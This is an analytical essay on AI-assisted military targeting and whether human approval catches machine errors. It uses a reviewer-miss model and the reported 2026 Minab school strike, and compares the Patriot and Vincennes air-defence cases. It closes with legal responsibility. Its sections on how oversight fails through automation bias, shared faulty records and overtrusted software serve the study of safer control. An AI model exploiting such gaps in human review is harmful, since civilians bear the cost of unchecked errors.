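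For these reasons, the figures can't reliably predict how often a fielded model would recommend an unlawful strike, but they can help a force decide what to vary in its own tests. It could run a few hundred past reports through its real prompt template, each with and without a deadline, with and without a remark from the commander, and in two languages. This kind of test works even when testers don't know the right answer for a report, as is often the case. For example, if a report places a pickup 60 metres from a clinic, a deadline doesn't change that distance. If adding "decision needed by 16:00" changes "refer" to "nominate" much more often than repeating the same prompt does, the deadline is affecting a judgement that the force wanted to base on the distance to the clinic.

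## Whether human approval catches the machine's errors

A deadline can change a model's answer from "refer" to "nominate", but an officer still has to approve the nomination before anyone attacks. Supporters of fielding these models count on that officer to stop most of the errors. How many she stops depends on how often she misjudges a case and whether she tends to misjudge the same cases as the model.

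Suppose a system gets 2 percent of its nominations wrong, and a reviewer misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, 20 are wrong. The reviewer stops 18 of them and 2 get through, which is 0.2 percent of the total.

This assumes that the system and the reviewer fail independently, so that the system's errors are no harder for her to spot than the errors used to measure her 10 percent. Suppose the authoritative database lists a clinic as a barracks. The system reads the entry and nominates the building. The reviewer looks the building up in the same database, finds "barracks" and approves. She has followed the procedure, and she would approve the same nomination every time. If all the system's errors came from wrong entries like this, nearly the whole 2 percent could pass.

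Most systems will fall somewhere in between. Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $m$ the share of ordinary errors that a reviewer misses, and $s$ the share of the system's errors that come from a record the reviewer also trusts. If she misses all of those, the share of nominations that are wrong and get through is

$$e\,\bigl(s + (1-s)\,m\bigr)$$

With $k$ reviewers who are otherwise independent of each other, $m^k$ replaces $m$. Using the same 2 and 10 percent, the number of wrong nominations that get through per 1,000 is:

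| Share of errors that come from a shared record | One reviewer | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.0002 |
| A fifth | 5.6 | 4 |
| Half | 11 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

Five reviewers will catch far more errors than one if their mistakes are independent. But if 20 in every 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a fifth of those errors come from a record that every reviewer trusts, 4 wrong nominations in every 1,000 will be approved no matter how many reviewers check that record.

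A force can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some in an exercise. Changing a distance in a nomination so that it disagrees with the database tests how well reviewers check one against the other. To test whether reviewers catch errors in records that they and the machine both rely on, the organisers have to put the error in the database itself and leave the correct information somewhere else, such as in a recent photograph.

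Exercises also need many errors to measure precisely how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers miss 2 of 20 errors, the true miss rate could be from about 1 to 32 percent. Missing 30 of 300 narrows that to between about 7 and 14 percent, but if only 2 percent of nominations are wrong, the exercise needs 15,000 nominations to include 300 errors. The organisers could plant errors more often, though reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they would in a war.

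### A staff that asked the model first

Reviewers can also miss visible errors. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to stop looking for problems because the software hasn't flagged any.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an example of the first kind from a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were officers on a course for the staffs of theatre armies, which run the Army's operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had learned from earlier experiments to discourage the team from using it at first. As soon as the players had permission, they asked it for a plan.

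The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised it wouldn't work. Even then, one member deferred to the software: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that this bias delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

These officers could see what resources they had, so their mistake didn't come from a hidden record. Seeing the machine's plan first seems to have raised $m$, the share of ordinary errors they missed. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one team and one remark, Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Staffs also stick to bad plans that a colleague suggested, and we can't tell from one game whether the cause was that habit or trust in a machine.

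In another exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they didn't simply accept its output. However, the lead facilitator noticed that the students had left out Taiwan, and the model's output never mentioned it either.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about situations without precedent. A simpler explanation is that the students and the model both left out Taiwan because they worked from the same documents, and neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. A model trained on so much text about China would probably have brought up Taiwan if asked what the papers were missing.

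Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem themselves before consulting a model, and that their training include watching models fail. The first measure would help keep a reviewer's judgement independent, but it would take some extra time.

### Accepting by habit

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first. According to GZERO Media, he changed his mind, then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

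We can't tell from the story whether any of the targets he accepted were wrong. If the system was usually right, a careful reviewer would also have clicked "accept" most of the time, so the habit of accepting everything is hard to detect. With a system that is right 98 percent of the time, someone who accepts everything lets through about two errors per 100 nominations, whereas a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten lets through 0.2 on average. Their commander could hardly tell the two apart by their results, especially if nobody learns that a strike hit the wrong place. Planting errors among the nominations would help, as would logging which images and reports each reviewer opened.

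A less accurate system gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and concern computer vision, not language models. Poor visibility can also make human and machine errors coincide, because an analyst who checks the machine's work against the same foggy image will probably struggle too.

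### The strike on the Minab school

The worst known failure of review in the Iran war happened on its first day, 28 February 2026, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school. Its account is based on Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials.

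The reported death tolls differ:

- Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in a report carried as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.
- Minab's general prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.
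- Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, also counts at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
- Iranian state media reported the deaths of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.
- A July letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in total.

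President Trump at first claimed, without evidence, that Iran had done it. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, and by mid-October the Pentagon had not released its report. Almost everything known about the decision therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and their accounts differ on some points.

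### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which relays a CNN report of 7 July. Bloomberg's sources date the walls and entrances to around 2017, and say that images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

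The main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) said the analyst had raised concerns about whether the building was really part of a base. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

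The Pentagon was replacing MIDB, a database from the 1980s whose data people enter by hand. Its AI-supported successor, MARS, was reportedly years behind schedule, so official targeting data still depended on MIDB.

CNN's sources said that the records for several targets, including the base next to the school, were more than ten years old. But *The New York Times*, as cited by Bloomberg, found that targeting officials had used satellite images that were about seven years old and didn't show the school. This is puzzling because the fence and the football field had already appeared by then. The officials may have had poorer images than the commercial ones, or one of the dates may be wrong.

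Minab resembles the hypothetical case of a clinic that has moved while the database still lists its old address. A rule-based system that took its facts from the same database would also have treated the Minab school as a military site. The four-rule gate wouldn't have identified it as a school either, because the gate protects only listed sites.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's three sources said that the system for developing targets marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. CNN was also told, "It was obviously old info." A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list, and senior commanders approved some of the marked ones anyway. Straight Arrow News reports that two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

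If this account is right, the commanders' mistake was close to the opposite of automation bias, because they overruled a simple automatic check that had worked.

The officers who reportedly ignored alerts before the school strike in Iran may have seen the same warning many times. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites CNN's finding that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning that the intelligence was old, and two of the 400 were schools. All 400 warnings would be accurate, but they wouldn't help a commander pick out the schools. She would have to send all 400 targets back for checking or accept the risk on all of them.

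A written rule could have taken that choice away from her by blocking any target whose record nobody had checked in the past year. It would have blocked the school as a target even if nobody noticed that it was a school. It would also have held back the other 399 targets until analysts had checked them.

The effect of that delay would have depended on the target. Analysts had thousands of records to update and too little time, so they began with mobile targets and places that posed an immediate threat to American forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense because a launcher can drive away. But it is only safe if unchecked buildings stay off the target list, and the school was on the list for the first day.

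Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets chosen in advance "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack, especially in a war that a country starts by choice.

### The people in the chain

Before the launch, the target passed through several groups, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who develop targets), lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, also relaying Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout, as the calculation predicts when everyone relies on the same record. A lawyer who asks whether it is lawful to strike an IRGC facility will probably get a correct answer, but that answer does not apply if the building is a school.

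A civilian-harm specialist might have been more independent, because part of the job is to ask who is in a building now. The Pentagon once had about 200 people doing this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that number by around 90 percent, which left Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. No specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that such a review wasn't mandatory but would have been another chance to discover that civilians used the site.

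Even ten specialists would have had little time for each target. If the staff had three days to prepare 1,000 targets and each specialist worked 12 hours a day, ten could have spent about 22 minutes on each target, and one could have spent about two. They would have had to choose which targets to examine, and they might have skipped a site that the database listed as a base. Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

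### What part Maven played

Bloomberg's sources also describe something closer to automation bias. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said some staff at Central Command seemed to trust Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated intelligence or contradictions in the data. If so, these staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the data, rather than following bad advice from the software.

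A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People who know its contracts agreed that the US government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract covers.

Palantir's reply covers what it had agreed to provide, but safety depends more on what the staff believed they had. If the reviewers thought Maven was checking for old data, and Maven was built on the assumption that someone else had already done so, then nobody checked. A safety case would have had to state that assumption.

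The Bloomberg and CNN accounts may describe different people and different programs, which would explain why the staff trusted software too much in one and commanders ignored it in the other. The age warnings came from the targeting databases, while the misplaced trust concerned Maven. An officer could have overruled the warning because he expected Maven to catch any serious problem, but no one has reported that this happened. It is also unclear whether the people who overestimated Maven handled the school.

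Nothing published so far establishes that a language model chose the school. The Minab site had been listed in the database as a military facility for years, so an ordinary database search for IRGC facilities would have found it. The site went through Maven and was among the recommended targets for the first day, so Maven may have influenced its priority. But Maven has many components, and Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, cites US officials as saying that models such as Claude help identify points of interest and don't directly create targets.

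The same report says officials familiar with the investigation thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and human error was more likely. Bloomberg's later reporting is compatible with this. A person failed to update the record, and reliance on AI may have made others less likely to notice. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that the problem is the Defense Department, not the use of AI in targeting.

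Supporters of generative models can draw a more hopeful lesson from the case. An analyst's note had the correct information, but nobody connected it to the database entry, and language models are supposed to be good at finding such connections in large amounts of text. With access to both systems, a model might have flagged the conflict in seconds. Force planners could test this cheaply by mixing real notes about sites that have changed with thousands of irrelevant ones and counting how many conflicts the model finds. A model that found most of them would be useful, but if reviewers then stopped looking for the rest, the force would have the same problem it reportedly had with Maven.

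### What "86 seconds" measures

The War on the Rocks contributor's figure of 86 seconds per decision is the average interval between the first day's thousand strikes. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because the staff had assessed and approved the opening targets beforehand. The figure therefore doesn't support the explanation critics often give for such mistakes, which is the pace of AI-assisted war.

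According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving the staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. If they had three days and 20 teams worked around the clock, a team could spend about 86 minutes on each target, sixty times the well-known figure of about 86 seconds. With five successive checks, each check would take about 17 minutes. But if a single senior officer had to approve all 1,000 targets and worked 16 hours a day, he had less than three minutes for each.

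The answer depends heavily on what these sums assume about the staff, and we can't tell from them how long anyone spent on Minab. The Pentagon's investigators examined computer logs, which might show how long each reviewer had the file open, but the Pentagon has published nothing from the logs.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports this concern but suggests that speed is only part of the problem. Another hour rereading the database entry would have changed nothing, but checking a recent image might have saved the school. If finding and examining a recent image took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.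 This is a minimum, since sites where the image was inconclusive would take longer to check, but it is still small next to the scale of the campaign.

A force could therefore set a minimum check as well as a minimum time. For a fixed site, it might require a reviewer to examine an image less than a month old and write down what she thinks the building is before the software shows her the database's classification. If the two differed, the target would go back to the analysts. She could still be wrong, since a school inside a walled compound might look like a barracks from above, but her mistakes would no longer come from the same source as the machine's.

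### What has changed since the strike

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify the target, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". These functions resemble the standing critic that the War on the Rocks contributor proposed.

The new functions' usefulness will depend partly on which systems they can search. They might catch another case like Minab if they can search the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note. But if they only compare entries within the main database, they would not flag a site that the database consistently lists as a base. Palantir hasn't published test results for the new functions. They also give staff a better reason to expect Maven to catch old data, so it becomes more important for staff to know how often Maven misses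 it.

The Pentagon has been slow to investigate its own error. Analysts normally assess the results of a strike in three stages, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They finished the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. One US official told CNN that a separate investigation by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage, while another source said both could have run at the same time.

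That officer submitted his findings in April. The US official said the report had been delayed since then because failures that went back years needed further investigation. Bloomberg's sources said in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The investigation was officially still going on. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

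The delay does practical as well as political harm. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and their findings could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings.

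## How rule-based systems have performed in combat

If targeting software failed mainly because it was opaque, software with readable rules should have a much better record. Air defence is the best place to check, because its crews have fought with rule-based systems for decades. The US Army's Patriot fires missiles from the ground, and the Navy's Aegis fires them from ships. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists both among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Crews can also use the computer for advice and decide themselves whether to fire.

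Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado with a crew of two and an American F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

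### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers this signal automatically. One of the computer's categories was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes what went wrong:

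1. The Tornado's transponder didn't answer. It had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
2. The descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
3. The Patriot crew's screen displayed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
4. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

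The computer applied its criteria as written, and the crew followed their orders. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation found no negligence. The fault was in the criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the flight path was changing.

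A second identification code, the unencrypted Mode 1, might have saved the aircraft. All coalition aircraft used it, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The programmers, and later the investigators, could read the criteria, but the crew had only a minute to decide and only a symbol to go by. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. The crew could not tell from an icon that a descending friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would produce the same symbol.

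Less is publicly known about the F/A-18, which the computer had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and according to its summary, there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Even when a system's rules are readable, investigators may not be able to fully explain a failure if too little was recorded.

The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, according to the US Army Research Laboratory. That fits two aircraft and nine missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Very rare errors can make up a large share of engagements when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. By the rule of three, testers would have needed 60,000 clean passes by friendly aircraft to show that the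 rate was below 1 in 20,000. (The true rate per pass may have been higher or lower, since some sorties never came near a Patriot and others passed several.)

### What the investigators could fix

Because the criteria were written down, the British inquiry could identify the ones that had failed and recommend how to narrow them. It could not have done this with a neural network, which has no written criteria to edit.

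Narrower criteria may also exclude a real missile with an unusual flight path. The inquiry's remedy depends on knowing which missiles the enemy has, and someone has to revise the criteria for each new war.

Most of the other remedies did not involve the classification rules. The Royal Air Force's strike commander wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and the cockpit warning to cover every kind of transponder failure. The inquiry called for closer coordination between air route planners and the people who ran operations. By December 2004, the US Army was reporting changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would also require new displays and training.

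CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the case to warn that automation can reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake. Ordinary written criteria were enough to introduce a new kind of mistake in this case.

### Iran Air Flight 655

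On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the plane and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The crew had made two mistakes about the aircraft. The tapes showed it climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting an ordinary code in a mode that civil aircraft use.

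First, the crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. A sailor had used a separate device to read transponder replies, and it briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the device to listen for replies from the area around the airport, and it stayed on that area as the airliner flew away. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself recorded only the civil aircraft's code.

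Then, in the last minute or so, another sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists suggested that stress and fatigue had led him to reject information that didn't fit the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking his console. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

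Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that it had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring his warnings.

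If Crowe was right, the standing orders for American ships in the region may have mattered more than the misread altitude. They told crews to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner therefore started with a hostile label, and the crew had only minutes to disprove it. Crist ordered a correction to this guidance after the shootdown. One of the ship's automatic rules was much narrower. It labeled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" only if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner was at 13,500 feet and flying at about 380 knots when the missiles hit it.

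The displays also made the altitude easier to get wrong. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller console and compare it with an earlier one. Crowe recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The display problem is evidence against the view that the crews were mainly to blame, and it supports *Machine Failing* (2024), which treats the Vincennes and Patriot cases as failures of software development and acquisition. Still, the correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the air-defence adviser, so the displays don't fully explain the error.

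### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis offer almost the same range of modes. Operators can identify every aircraft themselves, leave that to the computer, let the computer select threats for them to fire at, or let it fire unless someone stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the US Army used these modes on Patriot with how the US Navy used them on Aegis.

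The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills with little practice in judgement. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track aircraft. In at least some of the friendly-fire shootdowns, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person confirmed it. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias.

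The Navy relied more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, and a training manual from 1991 warns them that the identification equipment may not be working. It recommends sending other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, it tells sailors to assume the contact is an enemy, a rule that would also have classed the Tornado as one.

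Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes incident as an example of harm from trusting automation too little. The air-defence adviser's testimony fits this reading, though they overstate the case in saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis had recorded accurate clues, but the crew had to work out from them what the aircraft was.

The comparison suggests that a force can't solve the problem just by moving control towards the person or towards the machine. It can't establish which service's approach is safer, because the incidents are few and 15 years apart, and the Patriot crew had about a minute while the Vincennes tracked the airliner for seven minutes.

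### Where written rules run out

In the Tornado case, rules that were each reasonable combined badly. One treated a missing transponder reply as grounds for suspicion, another classified some fast objects descending towards a radar as missiles, and a third let a crew fire at a missile that was about to hit them. Together, they permitted an attack on a friendly aircraft that was coming in to land with a broken transponder.

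Large sets of rules are much harder to test than the four-rule gate. A system with 30 yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion combinations, and real systems also depend on timing and on messages from other equipment. In 1988, for example, two American ships gave the airliner different track numbers on a shared data link, and the network kept 4131 and discarded 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds. The investigators never satisfactorily explained the false reports of a descent, so it's unclear whether the reused number contributed to them.

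Some faults appear only after long use. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 Americans. The Register quotes a government audit that traced the failure to a software fault in the weapons control computer. The longer the computer ran, the less accurate its tracking calculation became, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. An engineer could read and correct the faulty calculation, but a short test could easily have missed it.

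Rules also need upkeep. Some systems rely on an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field and the relations between them. According to the Modern War Institute article, a comprehensive ontology takes a lot of work to build and is hard to adapt when the relations change as well as the data. If a militia changes sides, updating its entry from "enemy" to "friendly" is quick, but someone also has to find every rule that treats its trucks, radio frequencies or checkpoints as signs of the enemy. If they miss one, the system may still nominate the new ally's convoy as a target.

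Good rules can also fail when their inputs are wrong, as could have happened with the outdated database entry for the school in Minab. In Iraq, the coalition's encrypted identification system performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board wrote that many exercises had already revealed the problem, and it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. A force may therefore go to war with readable rules and a crucial input that it knows is unreliable.

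### Coding the law of war

Some legal rules are hard to write as code in the first place. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A program might express this as

$$\text{block if } \frac{H}{A} > k$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the point at which the harm becomes excessive.

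None of these has an agreed value. Engineers can estimate a bomb's blast radius from physics, but $H$ also depends on who will be in the building. $A$ depends on how people will react. Destroying a bridge may trap an enemy brigade tonight and achieve nothing tomorrow if the brigade has already crossed. As CSET points out, no models accurately predict human interactions. The law doesn't provide a number for $k$ either. A commander could enter her own values, but the program would then only divide one of her judgements by another.

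Civilian status is difficult for a different reason: civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A rule such as "an armed man is a fighter" would misclassify a police officer, and perhaps a farmer guarding his animals. It would also treat a man who is about to lay down his rifle as a lawful target. Exceptions help only if a sensor or an observer can detect the facts they depend on, and intentions often cannot be seen from the air.

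Supporters of rule-based systems can fairly reply that a rule is useful even if it blocks only clear violations and leaves other cases to people. One rule might block any strike on a listed hospital unless a named officer has recorded why the hospital lost its protection. Another might send any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians to a higher commander. Neither rule requires a formula for proportionality. If no rule blocks a strike, the screen should display "not blocked" instead of "approved", so that staff don't assume the strike has been found lawful.

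Iran Air Flight 655 is a hard test of this reply. A ban on firing at any aircraft that transmits a civil code inside a civil air corridor would have saved the airliner. But Iranian military aircraft had sometimes flown civil routes and transmitted all kinds of codes, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might choose a corridor for cover. An enemy who learned of the ban could use it to approach the ship.

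A more modest rule could block a launch when a spoken report contradicts the recorded altitude, until someone checks the console. The enemy couldn't exploit this rule just by flying in a civil corridor, and it resembles Crowe's recommendation that officers confirm important reports. It would have corrected the false report of a descent, but if Crowe was right about the captain, the ship might still have fired.

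### When a trained model supplies the facts

In a hybrid system, any errors the trained model makes pass into the written rules as facts.

Suppose a gate blocks any strike on an ambulance but relies on an image-recognition model to identify each vehicle. The model learned mainly from pictures of ambulances with a red cross. In a country where ambulances carry a red crescent, it recognises only 70 percent of them and labels the rest as military trucks. If the system nominates every vehicle labelled as a military truck and 200 ambulances appear in the photographs, the gate protects 140 and lets the other 60 through as targets. The log lists each of the 60 as a military truck, and a reviewer who checks the rule will find nothing wrong with it.

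This resembles the Tornado case, where a correct program received no reply from a broken transponder. But the ways a transponder might fail are much easier to list than the pictures a neural network will misread.

The force can reduce the danger by requiring a second fact from a source that fails for different reasons. Suppose the local health ministry notifies the force of ambulance journeys, and the gate also blocks strikes on vehicles that match a notice. If the notices cover 90 percent of journeys, and the gaps are unrelated to the model's errors, the number of ambulances the gate fails to protect falls from 60 to 6. The number would fall less if the notices were least complete in remote areas and the model had also been trained on the fewest pictures of ambulances from there.

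## Who is answerable when an output is wrong

If a gate lets through a strike on an ambulance because an image-recognition model labelled the ambulance a truck, the log will record that every rule worked. Nobody ordered an attack on an ambulance, and nobody can fully explain why the model mislabelled it. The victims' families will still want to know who is answerable for the deaths, and some philosophers think there may be no such person when machines of this kind are involved.

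### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out this argument in a 2004 article called "The responsibility gap". People usually blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have foreseen and controlled it. If a lift falls because the cable was too thin, the designer should have known better, and if the cable had rusted through, the owner should have replaced it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so it would be wrong to use weapons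 if nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause.

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them. A deployed language model has usually stopped learning, which makes it more predictable, but its users still can't foresee every output.

The usual reply to Matthias is that a commander who relies on a tool is answerable for relying on it, even if she can't predict each output. An artillery officer can't predict where any single unguided rocket will land, but he knows roughly how widely they scatter. If he fires them at a fuel depot next to a crowded market, it is no defence that nobody could have known this particular rocket would hit the market. A commander who knows that a model gets 2 percent of its nominations wrong knows that 1,000 nominations will contain about 20 errors. She can't tell which ones are wrong, but she chose to take the risk, and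 others can ask whether she had good reason to and what she did to catch the errors.

This reply is weaker if the captain doesn't know the model's error rate, perhaps because the enemy has started using decoys or the supplier has replaced the model. Using a tool of unknown reliability is still a choice, and often a reckless one. But if her superiors installed the tool, told her to use it and left her two minutes per target, most of the responsibility is theirs. An investigator can establish who decided to depend on the model, and on what evidence, even if nobody can explain why the model made its mistake.

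Commanders have also never needed the full grounds for everything they are told, and they act on reports from informants whose names they don't know. NATO intelligence staffs grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. A grade of "C3" means that the source is fairly reliable and the information is possibly true. A model's "nominate" output has no such grade unless testers have measured how often the model is right about that kind of report.

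### What the law requires of a commander

The main treaty text, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target isn't civilian. When Britain joined, it stated that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school or house has no military use if there is doubt. The United States has never joined the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 it has also told commanders, in its Law of War Manual, to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

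Judges assess a commander's decision on the information she had at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of laying waste to northern Norway without military need. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought he might have been wrong, but that the situation as it appeared to him could justify an honest decision. (They convicted him on other charges.)

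An officer who approves a model's nomination in good faith can use the same defence, but good faith doesn't excuse her from checking it. The information reasonably available to her includes what she could have learned by opening a recent image or asking when someone last checked the record. Her defence is weak if she doesn't know how often the tool makes mistakes and never asked.

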